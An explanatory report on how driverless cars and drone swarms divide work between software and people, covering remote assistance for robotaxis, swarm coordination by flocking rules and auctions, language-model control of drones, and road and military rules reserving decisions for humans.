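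Control software turns the chosen manoeuvre into commands for the steering, brakes and motor, and corrects the car if it strays from the planned path. Engineers tune this software beforehand, partly for the passengers' comfort. The whole cycle takes milliseconds and then repeats, so a person could not approve each decision.

Iapaolo asked the engineer where in the car the decision is made. The engineer named the planning software, but added that it is only as good as the information it gets from perception. Iapaolo concludes that no single component makes the decision, and that the people who shaped the training data also contribute to it. This is a good answer to surveys such as MIT's Moral Machine, which ask whom a car should kill in an unavoidable crash and assume that the car can identify exactly who is in front of it. Responsibility for a mistake isn't always spread evenly, though. If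 the perception software misses a cyclist, a faultless planner may still steer into her.

### One network from sensors to path

Engineers used to build most of these steps separately and write much of the planning by hand. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Wayve, a developer of self-driving software, instead trained a single neural network for the entire driving task. Tesla has moved towards the same approach. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that separate modules had been much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, it is hard to write a rule for how far a car should cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room when another car is coming, but a network can learn this judgement from many examples of driving. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI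 is the future of self-driving* reports that Elluswamy contrasts this "end-to-end" method with competitors' separate modules for perception, planning and control.

The cyclist still has to affect the car's path, so the network must do something equivalent to detecting her and predicting where she will go. But it need not produce a list that an engineer could read to check whether it classified her correctly. Engineers also write fewer rules about when to overtake, and instead have to decide which examples of driving the network should learn from and whether the result is good enough.

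Waymo's current design falls between the two. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that engineers train end to end, so an error in the final path can lead to adjustments all the way back to perception. Its parts exchange information mostly as "embeddings", long strings of numbers that the model has learned to use and people cannot readily interpret. The model also outputs descriptions of objects and the road layout that engineers and other software can check. A separate program in the car then verifies each path the model proposes.

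The model has two routes from sensors to path. The fast one merges camera, lidar and radar readings so the car can react quickly. The slower one uses a vision-language model, which combines images with general knowledge and which Waymo trained with the help of Google's Gemini. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The fast route might find nothing in the way, while the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or go another way. A system diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows written rationales among the language model's outputs. The system's final outputs in the diagram include driving actions and predictions about other road users. If this works as Waymo intends, the machine has also taken over part of contingency handling, because it notices that a scene is strange and works out what that implies.

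Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky, because even the best AI models hallucinate and a car on the road cannot start again. He was describing rivals' systems, and neither his argument nor Elluswamy's shows which design drives better. Waymo's design clearly makes it easier to work out who or what made a mistake, because investigators can check whether the software reported an object, such as a cyclist.

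Preparation now needs fewer people. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving, but its cars have now driven far more miles by themselves than its staff recorded while driving. A program called the Critic searches those autonomous miles for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the software on them and tests the new version in simulation. Waymo (2026) reports that the software has practised for billions of miles in virtual worlds. The company releases a new version only after its "safety framework" has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk, but the 2025 account does not specify how much of that judgement people make.

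People still set the operational design domain, and they can change it quickly. In September 2026, Tesla's paid robotaxis ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi will be a 24/7 service* (2026), and Elluswamy tied night service to the next part of a software upgrade. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, and that Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. The regulators had cited trouble with closed lanes, construction zones and a rolling police roadblock. A nervous driver might avoid the freeway for similar reasons, but in a driverless fleet officials and managers make that choice for every car at once.

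### A request for help

When the software cannot interpret a scene, the car can contact a person. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a company that makes driverless lorries, compares this to a dispatcher passing information to a human lorry driver. The document is one of seven replies to Senator Edward Markey, who in February 2026 asked American self-driving companies about their remote staff. Most of the help described in the replies is remote assistance as J3016 defines it.

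Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car approaching a building site where the traffic cones are laid out unusually and the software cannot tell which lane they are meant to close. The car sends a question to an available human agent with the right certification. Waymo's letter to Markey says a car may also send a question as an extra precaution, even when the software could confidently proceed. The agents do not watch any car between requests.

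The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. Bainbridge described how an operator who suddenly has to act has no sense of what has been happening. Rewinding partly solves this problem. Zoox's letter describes a tool that also shows its staff the car's planned next action.

When the question is about cones, the agent may only have to say which lane is closed. In harder cases, an agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or draw a suggested path. An agent who gives a more detailed answer makes more of the decision.

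The software keeps making its own decisions while it waits for the agent, and according to Waymo it usually resolves the question before the agent replies. Otherwise the answer arrives within seconds, and the software compares it with what the sensors now detect. It can follow, delay or reject the advice. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so. If a stopped car cannot start moving again, Waymo may send roadside staff to retrieve it manually.

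The companies all assured Markey that their software would disregard dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a cyclist in the proposed path, and Motional similarly mentions an object in the way. The assurance is more believable for collisions than for traffic rules, because a car can check for obstacles with its own sensors. It has much less information for judging advice about what something means, since it asked because its own reading was uncertain. A car that cannot tell whether a bus is loading children has little basis for rejecting the answer "No", and in Austin the Waymo car followed that wrong answer.

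### Seven companies' limits on remote staff

Waymo's staff may only advise its cars. The company told Markey that it has never used remote driving, and that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, checked in 2025 whether its practices counted as remote assistance and confirmed that they followed the industry's guidelines. Waymo has nevertheless built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it is out of the traffic. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. This seems to be more than advice, since a person would decide when the car moves, though not steer it continuously.

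According to its letter, Tesla gives remote staff much more authority. They may change the car's path or destination and nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they may drive it directly. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, though Tesla writes elsewhere in the letter that the car must be stationary, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Direct control is meant to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. This is remote driving as J3016 defines it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counts five crash reports in which a remote operator was driving.

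In May Mobility's system, the machine more often makes the first proposal. To do something outside its pre-approved behaviour, a car can propose a choice for a member of staff to approve, though staff can also make suggestions. According to May Mobility's letter, staff have no access to the steering or brakes, and the software must validate whatever they suggest and can adjust, delay or reject it. This resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a computer acts if a person approves, but adds a second check by the computer after the approval.

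Motional's cars likewise stop and send a proposed plan, which an agent may approve or replace, for instance with two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Motional then uses some of the plans that its staff have reviewed as training data. An agent who solves a problem for one car may therefore be doing in advance the work of agents who would have helped other cars later. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That suggests the software has learned to get round more of them, although a falling share does not show that the total number of requests has fallen. (How often cars need help, and how many people provide it, are questions for fleet data.)

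Aurora has to plan for lorries travelling at motorway speed. Its remote specialists cannot drive them, and Interiano writes that a lorry's safety should not be affected if no specialist answers, whatever the reason. The lorry would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. According to Nuro's letter, its vehicle would similarly bring itself to a safe state if it lost its connection completely.

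*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, treats such stops as evidence that the vehicles rely on people. The companies argue that the stops show the vehicles are safe without people. Both can be right, because a car may need a person's help to finish a trip but not to avoid a crash. However, the companies' argument depends on the car having somewhere safe to stop, and Markey's office points out that the car might need advice to get there.

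### What the delays mean

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote worker. The companies gave Markey's office these one-way figures, some of them in follow-up correspondence:

| Company | Reported one-way latency |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Waymo | Median of about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for centres abroad |
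| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 from agent to car |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels about four metres in that time, so a remote driver would see the road from about four metres behind the car's current position. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car would travel about 1.3 metres, which is still enough to hit a parked car in a tight space. Of the seven companies, Tesla has the most reason to publish its latency, because its staff may drive the cars remotely.

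The 300-millisecond figure is not a limit for advice, and Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets one. The figures in the table also leave out most of the delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the company's connection to the blink of an eye, but Waymo's letter puts the average time between a request and an answer at "a matter of seconds", because the agent has to look at the scene and respond. If that takes five seconds, the extra tenth of a second needed to reach a centre abroad hardly matters. A cyclist at 5 metres per second covers half a metre in a tenth of a second and 25 metres in five seconds. The car has to check that the advice still fits before it moves, whichever centre answers.

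Waymo and Zoox both state that their cars don't rely on advice from remote agents to avoid collisions. If so, the argument from Markey's office that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance doesn't hold. Latency could still matter when the meaning of a scene changes, such as when a bus switches on its red lights just after the car has sent the agent an image. A fast connection would help then, but it wouldn't stop an agent who sees the lights from misjudging them.

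### When somebody has to watch the road

Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to ordinary drivers. The name can mislead, because the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when the system makes a mistake. Much of the sensing and path planning can work as it does in a robotaxi, but the car doesn't have to send a question about the cones to a remote centre, because the driver is expected to notice them, work out what they mean and take over if the car picks the wrong lane.

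An update that Tesla began releasing in September 2026 partly reverses these roles. Teslarati reports that the system can now switch itself on while a person is driving by hand, if it detects an imminent collision that emergency braking may not prevent. It can then steer and accelerate as well as brake. It may also step in when the driver is badly distracted. Fitts and colleagues preferred this arrangement, but it lasts only while the person is driving by hand.

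Waymo argues that a company cannot get to a driverless car by gradually improving a driver-assistance system, a route it calls a "false summit" (quoted in Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*). The argument is reasonable because a supervised system can leave its hardest cases to the driver, whereas a driverless one needs software, remote staff or a safe stop to handle every one of them.

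Tesla has nevertheless put driverless cars on the road. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the Austin service appeared to be running without monitors in the cars. By early September, the fleet had driven a million miles unsupervised, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), and its new Cybercabs had no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's record is still much shorter than that of Waymo, which had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by then.

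The same report shows why the wording of company documents has to be read carefully. Tesla told Markey that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, but according to Teslarati, that service began with safety drivers in the cars. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a human monitor was still riding along in September 2026.

The table below shows how the companies intend to divide the work. The last column applies only to Tesla's emergency procedure.

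| Task | Supervised car | Driverless car on its own | Driverless car with remote advice | Tesla under direct remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images, setting the operational design domain | Relocated to company staff and contractors | Relocated to company staff and contractors | Relocated to company staff and contractors | Relocated to company staff and contractors |
| Choosing the destination | Driver | Passenger | Passenger; Tesla's staff can change it | Passenger; Tesla's staff can change it |
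| Perception of the road | Shared by driver and system | Removed; the car does it | Shared by car and agent | Remote operator, using video from the car |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | Delegated to the system; the driver can override it | Removed; the car does it | Shared; the agent advises and the car accepts, delays or rejects | Remote operator, at up to 10 mph |
| Avoiding a sudden collision | Shared; the driver must be ready to act | Removed; the car does it | Removed; the car does it | Remote operator, within limits set by the software |
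| Noticing something outside the routine | Driver, with some help from the system | Removed in most cases; the car does it | The car, which then sends a request | The car or a rider, who asks for help |
| Dealing with it | Driver | The car, by finding a way through or stopping | Relocated in part to the agent | Relocated to the remote operator |
| Coping with no answer or a lost link | Driver; no remote worker involved | The car needs no answer | The car carries on if it can, or stops safely | Not specified in Tesla's letter |

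## How published drone swarm designs divide the work

A drone in a swarm has to respond to its surroundings, as a driverless car does, and also coordinate with the other drones. Software handles much of what a group of pilots would settle by radio, such as how far apart to fly and who searches where. University researchers have published many methods for this, mostly for harmless missions such as looking for lost people or watching a fire. Armed forces publish much less. In 2017 the US Air Force released a video of 100 miniature aircraft flying together but gave no details of how they coordinated, and *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) does not count it as a scientific result. The published research is therefore a good guide to how a military swarm could fly and search, but a poor guide to how it would deal with targets.

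### Flying together without colliding

The basic rules come from computer animation. To animate a flock of birds without plotting a path for each one, Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave every simulated bird three rules, in order of priority: avoid colliding with nearby birds, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. No bird leads, and none has information about the whole flock. This limit turned out to be necessary, because in an earlier version every bird steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and a widely scattered flock would rush to a single point.

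The order of priority matters when the rules conflict. Reynolds first tried averaging them, but a left turn and a right turn could cancel out, and the bird could fly straight into a wall. He then gave the highest-priority rule as much of the bird's limited acceleration as it needed and left the rest for the others. Reynolds thus decided in advance, for every bird, which rule comes first, a decision a human pilot makes in the moment when breaking formation to miss a mast.

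These rules alone produce what Reynolds calls "happy aimless flocking". To send the flock somewhere, he added a "migratory urge", a direction or a point that a person sets and every bird turns towards. Swarm operators often have much the same role today. *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (2020) describes real drones whose software adds up a push away from close neighbours, a pull towards the group and a pull towards a goal, with weights that the researchers chose. In *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026), a person specifies a shape and a path for its centre, and the software works out where each drone should be. (The method assumes open space with no obstacles.)

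Drones with different destinations need slightly different rules. Balázs and colleagues flew 100 drones back and forth between random points on the edge of a circle with a 125-metre radius. Ten times a second, each drone broadcast its position, speed and destination. Software on board each drone steered it towards its destination and clear of its neighbours' expected paths, pushed it away from any drone that came too close, and brought its speed closer to that of nearby drones. No computer on the ground planned the routes. None collided, but some came close enough that the researchers recommend wider spacing for anyone repeating the flight.

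People no longer have to steer the drones clear of each other, but they still decide how much risk of collision to accept. Wider spacing makes collisions rarer but lets fewer drones reach their destinations each minute, and Balázs and colleagues write that no setting can guarantee zero risk outdoors. They suggest choosing the spacing based on the price of a drone and the damage a collision might do. They also let some drones take priority over others, as ambulances do over cars, but someone has to set the order beforehand. The researchers decided what counted as good traffic, then used an automated search in simulation to tune many of the settings to produce it.

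### A search divided by auction

A drone can keep its distance by reacting to each neighbour separately, but dividing up a search requires agreement. In the usual method, called *consensus*, each drone sends its current value to the neighbours within range, updates it using the values it receives, and repeats this until all the values match. Drones can use this to agree on a meeting point, or on which stretch of a fire's edge each will watch. Pilots would settle these questions by talking, and one of them might also object that the whole plan is foolish. Drones can only agree on the quantities their designers gave them, and if they all carry the same wrong map, they will agree on a wrong answer.

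Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, combined consensus with bidding, and *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) still describes their method as a widely used baseline. Suppose that three drones are looking for a lost walker in three areas, and that each drone can reach them in this many minutes:

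| Drone | Lake shore | Wood | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Each drone's software estimates its travel times, as a pilot would for a search coordinator. The drone then bids its travel time for the area it can reach soonest, and the lowest bid wins. For example, drone A wins the lake shore with a bid of 2 against drone B's 3, while drone C bids 5 for the wood.

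The drones now exchange bids. Each drone keeps a list of the lowest bid for each area and which drone made it, and passes the list to drones within range. A's bid can therefore reach C through B even if A and C are out of range of each other. Once the lists match, A has the lake shore and C has the wood. This step replaces the coordinator's decision about which drone goes where.

B has lost and must bid again. Its time for the wood is 9 minutes and C's is 5, so B takes the ridge at 10 minutes. In a crewed search, B's pilot would have had to give way to A's, or the coordinator would have had to decide between them.

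Every area now has one drone, but this is not the best arrangement. The travel times add up to 17 minutes, and B takes 10 to arrive. Sending A to the wood, B to the lake shore and C to the ridge would take 13 minutes in total and have every drone in place after 6. A won the lake shore by one minute, and the bidding did not account for how badly placed B was for the other two areas. Choi and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, their method always ends with a conflict-free assignment. That assignment may not be the best one, but they also set a limit on how poor it can be.

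Soon after take-off, A develops a fault and lands. When its messages stop, the other two discard its bids and start the bidding again. B takes the lake shore, which it can reach in 3 minutes, and C keeps the wood, which it can reach in 5, so no drone covers the ridge. A second version of the method lets each drone bid for a list of areas to visit in turn. If a search takes 10 minutes, and the ridge is 8 minutes' flight from the lake shore and 4 from the wood, B could reach the ridge 21 minutes after the start and C after 19, so C adds it to its list. The drones have handled a failure that a coordinator would otherwise have had to notice and deal with, but a designer still had to decide beforehand how long a drone must be silent before the others treat it as lost.

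People also wrote the *cost function*, the formula that scores each option. Here it counts only travel time. If the walker's phone last connected from the ridge, a coordinator would want a drone there early, but under the first auction the ridge was the last place a drone reached. If the team subtracts six minutes from every bid for the ridge, C wins the ridge with a bid of 0, A takes the lake shore from B, and B goes to the wood. A drone then reaches the ridge after 6 minutes instead of 10, but the wood after 9 minutes instead of 5. Whoever chose six minutes decided how much the phone signal should count, and the drones cannot check whether that choice was sensible.

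Designers of other swarms have built in different preferences. *Dynamic Decentralized 3D Urban Coverage and Patrol with UAVs* (2024) uses the same kind of auction to cover city buildings, but its designers limit each drone to one building at a time to keep drones from moving between buildings. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm*, drones bid for clusters of nearby tasks because the 2009 method treats each task as independent. Auctions also have limits that designers cannot remove by changing the weights. According to *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018), a standard auction can produce arbitrarily bad results when new tasks keep arriving, and consensus methods do not seem well suited to such missions over short-range radio.

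### Central and decentralised planning

A central computer could have avoided the poor result in the first auction by comparing all six possible assignments. In a centrally planned group, this computer collects every drone's position and sends out the routes. The operator can review the whole plan before launch, move B to the lake shore, and see how that affects the other drones.

Balázs and colleagues object that central route planning gives the group a single point of failure, needs very stable communications and works poorly with large numbers of drones. The largest group they knew of in 2023 with central route planning in real time had 20 miniature drones, which flew indoors under a motion-capture system. Light shows have used more than 5,000 drones, but on paths fixed before take-off.

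In a decentralised swarm, there may be no complete plan for anyone to inspect. The operator has to infer what the drones are doing from where they go, which can be hard even for the person who wrote the rules. Reynolds complained of his simulated birds that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own". *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), argues that operators need to predict a swarm's behaviour at least roughly, or they cannot tell what their commands will do. In one experiment it describes, people chose which of two behaviours would spread a simulated swarm more widely through a space with obstacles. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 80% over 50 trials, so people can learn to make such predictions, though in a far simpler setting than a real mission.

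Designers can predict a swarm's average behaviour much better than that of any single drone. In the 100-drone flight, the drones' average speed towards their destinations was 3.57 metres per second, close to the 3.52 in simulations with matching settings. This suggests that simulations can help predict traffic in general, but the average would not help somebody predict whether a particular drone will pass over a school.

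Operators do not always need to see every drone. Kolling and colleagues report a study in which people performed a search task just as well when the display showed only the swarm's centre and how widely the drones had spread. Such a display would presumably hide a single drone that had wandered off.

Correcting a decentralised swarm is also less direct. If the coordinator orders B to the lake shore by hand, the next round of bidding may send it back to the ridge unless the software treats the order as fixed. A swarm that is still settling into one formation may also reach the next one sooner if the operator waits before giving the new command, an effect researchers call "neglect benevolence". People struggle to spot the right moment without help from the display. Judging when to leave a group alone is a job that pilots of single aircraft never had, and one of the new jobs that Dekker and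 Woods would expect automation to create.

The effect of a communication failure depends on which link is lost. Under central planning, a drone that loses contact with the central computer has at best an old route and no way to get a new one. A decentralised swarm can carry on after losing contact with its operator, because its drones still communicate with each other. If they lose contact with each other, they may collide or do the same work twice. For example, if the swarm in the search splits into two groups that are out of range of each other, both may send a drone to the lake shore. Balázs and colleagues gave each drone a fail-safe for detected errors, which sent it home at a safe height or made it land immediately, depending on how serious the error was.

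Drones that can carry on without an operator are useful in a search for a missing walker, but dangerous in any task that is supposed to need a person's permission. A designer therefore has to specify which tasks continue after the link to the operator drops and which stop. A design might let drones keep avoiding one another while they are in the air, but prevent them from acting on any decision that someone on the ground has to approve.

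### Commanding a group

Kolling and colleagues give three reasons to keep an operator: a person can notice where the automation falls short, may have information that the robots lack, and can tell them when the goals change. Drawing on a map is a good way to give the robots information they lack. In the tablet interface of *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), the user marks regions for the robots to avoid and swipes to guide those nearby. An operator who knows that a field is flooded can mark it with one gesture, and the software works out how each robot should go round it.

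An operator can also choose a preset behaviour, such as "spread out" or "gather", from a menu. The designers work out the details of each behaviour beforehand, and the operator decides which one suits the situation. In a foraging task that Kolling and colleagues describe, untrained operators did better when they selected behaviours for the swarm than when they placed virtual beacons that triggered the same behaviours in nearby robots.

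Setting limits is more indirect. An operator might set the maximum distance between drones and let their other behavior follow from that. In one simulated system, the operator could mark regions as "hot", meaning likely to contain what the drones were looking for, and set how strongly these hints influenced each drone. The hints resemble the advice that Waymo's remote staff give, which the car does not have to follow, except that the drone operator also controls how much influence the hints have. Kolling and colleagues found no tests of that system with users.

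Steering one drone as a leader while the others follow is the closest to ordinary piloting. It gives more precise control but takes much more attention.

With most of these methods, the operator loses fine control over single drones, as *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019) points out. Drawing one boundary takes no more effort for a hundred drones than for ten, but measuring the workload of supervising them afterwards requires experiments. *Fluidic Body* (2026) objects that operators mostly specify geometry, such as a place to reach or a shape to hold, and cannot easily change how the swarm behaves on the way. Its method treats the swarm as an imaginary fluid whose properties the operator changes with hand movements, for instance to make the swarm flow around obstacles or push objects.

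### Orders in plain language

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) shows how much work even a short order can leave to a drone operator. To direct a few drones to a building by hand, the operator has to find its coordinates, plan routes for two drones, set their sensors, position a third drone to relay signals, and then watch and step in as needed. The paper proposes that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, take over much of this work.

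How much control the operator gives up depends on what the model is allowed to do. In *SkySim* (2026), a simulation environment, the model receives the drones' current positions and an instruction such as "form a triangle around the center", and replies with one target position per drone. It never controls the motors. If the reply is missing or in the wrong format, the drones continue following their previous command. This safeguard does not catch a correctly formatted reply that gives the wrong positions.

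*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) gave language models far more to do. A user described a mission in words, and the model ran ten simulated drones from take-off to landing with no further human help. It called ready-made functions, such as "take off" or "go to this point", and checked the results before choosing the next step. The researchers also added automatic reminders for mistakes the models made repeatedly, such as trying to end the mission while drones were still in the air.

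The researchers tested six models, with ten runs of each mission. When the drones had to cover a field and the model could call a planning program to work out their positions, GLM 4.7 succeeded in every run. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 20%, often because it failed to land the drones and switch them off. The researchers made the test much easier when they removed the planner. A run then succeeded if at least one drone took off and landed inside the field and there were no collisions. GPT-5.2's success rate rose to 100%, but Grok 4.1 Fast's fell from 70% to zero. In a formation mission with deliberately awkward routes, the best model succeeded in 60% of runs.

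The irrigation mission separates collecting information from acting on it. The drones had to read four sensors, and the model then had to turn on the water if the average humidity was too low or the temperature too high. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected every reading in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT-5.2 tended to water unnecessarily, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended to leave the water off when it was needed. GLM 4.7 always decided correctly. All six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Still, a line of ordinary code can apply such a rule every time, so there was no good reason outside an experiment to give this decision to a language model.

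The Pentagon wants plain-language control for military vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest with up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch input into instructions for a fleet. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan wanted commanders to give "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" rather than click through menus. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon announced in November 2026 that the programme had advanced, but it had not yet published the results.

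At least two successful entries included an OpenAI model. The *Los Angeles Times* article "OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition" (2026) cites unnamed people who said the model would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, with no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authorising targets. Some defence officials thought it important to limit generative AI to translation.

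The limit is clear for the Pentagon's own example, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (USVs are uncrewed boats), but much less clear for the kind of order Donovan described. If a search coordinator says "check the hillside, but hurry", somebody or something has to decide how much of the hillside to skip. A model that turns those words into search areas makes part of that decision, even if its designers call it a translator. One safeguard would be to show the coordinator the areas on a map before the drones leave and let the coordinator change them.

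### From flying to target approval

A design can delegate flying to the drones without delegating anything else. *Navigation* (getting each drone safely from place to place) and *search* (deciding which drone looks where) are the tasks that published designs delegate most fully. *Recognition* (deciding what a drone has found) can be shared between humans and machines. In one search-and-rescue concept that Kolling and colleagues describe, a robot that has a victim in view sends the information through the swarm to rescuers' head-mounted displays, and the rescuers then check for themselves and decide what to do.

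*Target approval* is a separate choice made after recognition. Barca's *A review of human swarm interaction* lists taking responsibility for high-risk decisions among the things a human operator can do, but none of the coordination methods above requires the operator to do it. An auction allocates whatever tasks are on its list. If people approve each target before adding it to the list, the bidding determines which drone responds. If recognition software adds targets by itself, the same auction assigns drones to attack targets that nobody has approved. A description of the bidding method alone therefore doesn't show whether a person approves the targets.

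An operator may also approve an action that a machine carries out later, after the scene has changed. A driverless car can use its sensors to check that a remote worker's advice still fits, but whether an approval still holds may depend on who has since walked into view. A designer could make approvals expire after a short time or require the operator to approve the action again when something changes, though either solution needs a working link to the operator.

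The Pentagon's announcement does not answer these questions for its own contest. Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker" and wanted that person always to understand what the system is doing and why, but a person can understand a decision without having to approve it.

| Task | What the drones or their software do | What people do | How the design divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping apart and flying together | All of it, many times a second | Choose the spacing and priorities beforehand | Removed; the choice of acceptable risk is relocated to designers |
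| Choosing where to search | Follow the boundaries given | Draw the area, or describe it in words | Kept by the operator; shared if a language model interprets the words |
| Assigning areas to drones | Bid, or follow a central plan | Write the cost function; change the plan where the design allows it | Delegated |
| Covering for a lost drone | Bid again, or wait for a new central plan | Decide beforehand what counts as a loss | Delegated while the operator can step in, otherwise removed |
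| Recognising what a drone has found | Flag possible finds | Check them | Shared where a person checks, otherwise removed |
| Approving a target | Nothing, if the design reserves approval | Approve or refuse each target | Kept by a person only if the design requires it |
| Timing an approved action | Wait for an order, or choose the moment | Give the order, or set limits in advance | Kept by a person or delegated |
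| Coping with a lost link to the operator | Carry on, hold position, return or land | Write the rule beforehand | Relocated; judgement at that moment is removed |

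## What laws and military directives reserve for people

Published methods for coordinating drones leave open whether a person approves each target. Lawmakers and defence ministries can settle such questions by reserving a task for a person. They have often done this in detail for driving, sometimes specifying times to the second, but for weapons they have mostly agreed on general phrases.

### Taking back the wheel

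UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' vehicle-rules database entry *UN R157* (2022).

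According to the text published by MarkLines, an automotive information service, the system must handle every situation while it is on, including its own failures, and the driver can override it at any time. When it reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. If the handover is foreseeable, for instance because the motorway is about to end, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. If something unexpected happens, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The demand must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop, but it may not begin stopping until at least ten seconds after the demand started, unless it has a severe failure.

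At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Regulation 157 includes several measures to keep the driver able to use that time. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive, using signs such as blinking or deliberate movement, and any film playing on the car's own display must stop when the transition demand begins. These checks can show that the driver is awake, but not that she has noticed a lorry in the next lane. The regulation therefore assigns contingencies to the driver but does not depend on her handling them successfully.

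Level 2 systems come under a separate UN regulation, which leaves responsibility with the driver, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database.

Neither regulation suits a car with nobody in the driver's seat. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two texts because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. One is UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries turn into their own national rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the second text requires manufacturers to have a system for managing safety, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document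 an argument that it can safely do all of the driving, and monitor cars after they go on sale.

Most of the work these rules reserve for people takes place before and after the trip. Engineers have to argue that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and officials have to judge the argument. Regulation 157 came into force nearly seven months after it was adopted. If Regulation 185 took as long, it would come into force in January 2027.

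### People responsible for a driverless car

Germany changed its road traffic act in 2021 to allow Level 4 cars in areas that the authorities have approved. Each car must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve particular manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. If a broken-down van blocks a lane and the only way past is across a solid centre line, the car may not decide by itself to break the traffic rule. It must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to approve the manoeuvre, but the car must still refuse one that would endanger anyone. The car must also seek a minimal risk condition if its radio link to the supervisor fails.

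German law requires a system of proposals and approvals much like May Mobility's. A German supervisor could still misjudge a scene as badly as the remote worker in Austin did, but the law at least requires the car to send information suitable for making the decision.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits where she could drive but isn't driving. While the system is on, prosecutors cannot charge her over how the car drives, for instance if it runs a red light, but she keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. When the car issues a "transition demand", she has a set period in which to take over. Once that period ends, she is legally responsible for the driving again, whether or not she has taken over. The Act requires the period to be long enough for her to prepare and take control, but does not specify a number of seconds.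 It also requires the car to be able to cope safely if she fails to take over.

A car that can travel without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, normally a company, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act thus assigns contingency handling to an organisation, and leaves details such as staffing to regulations and licences. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

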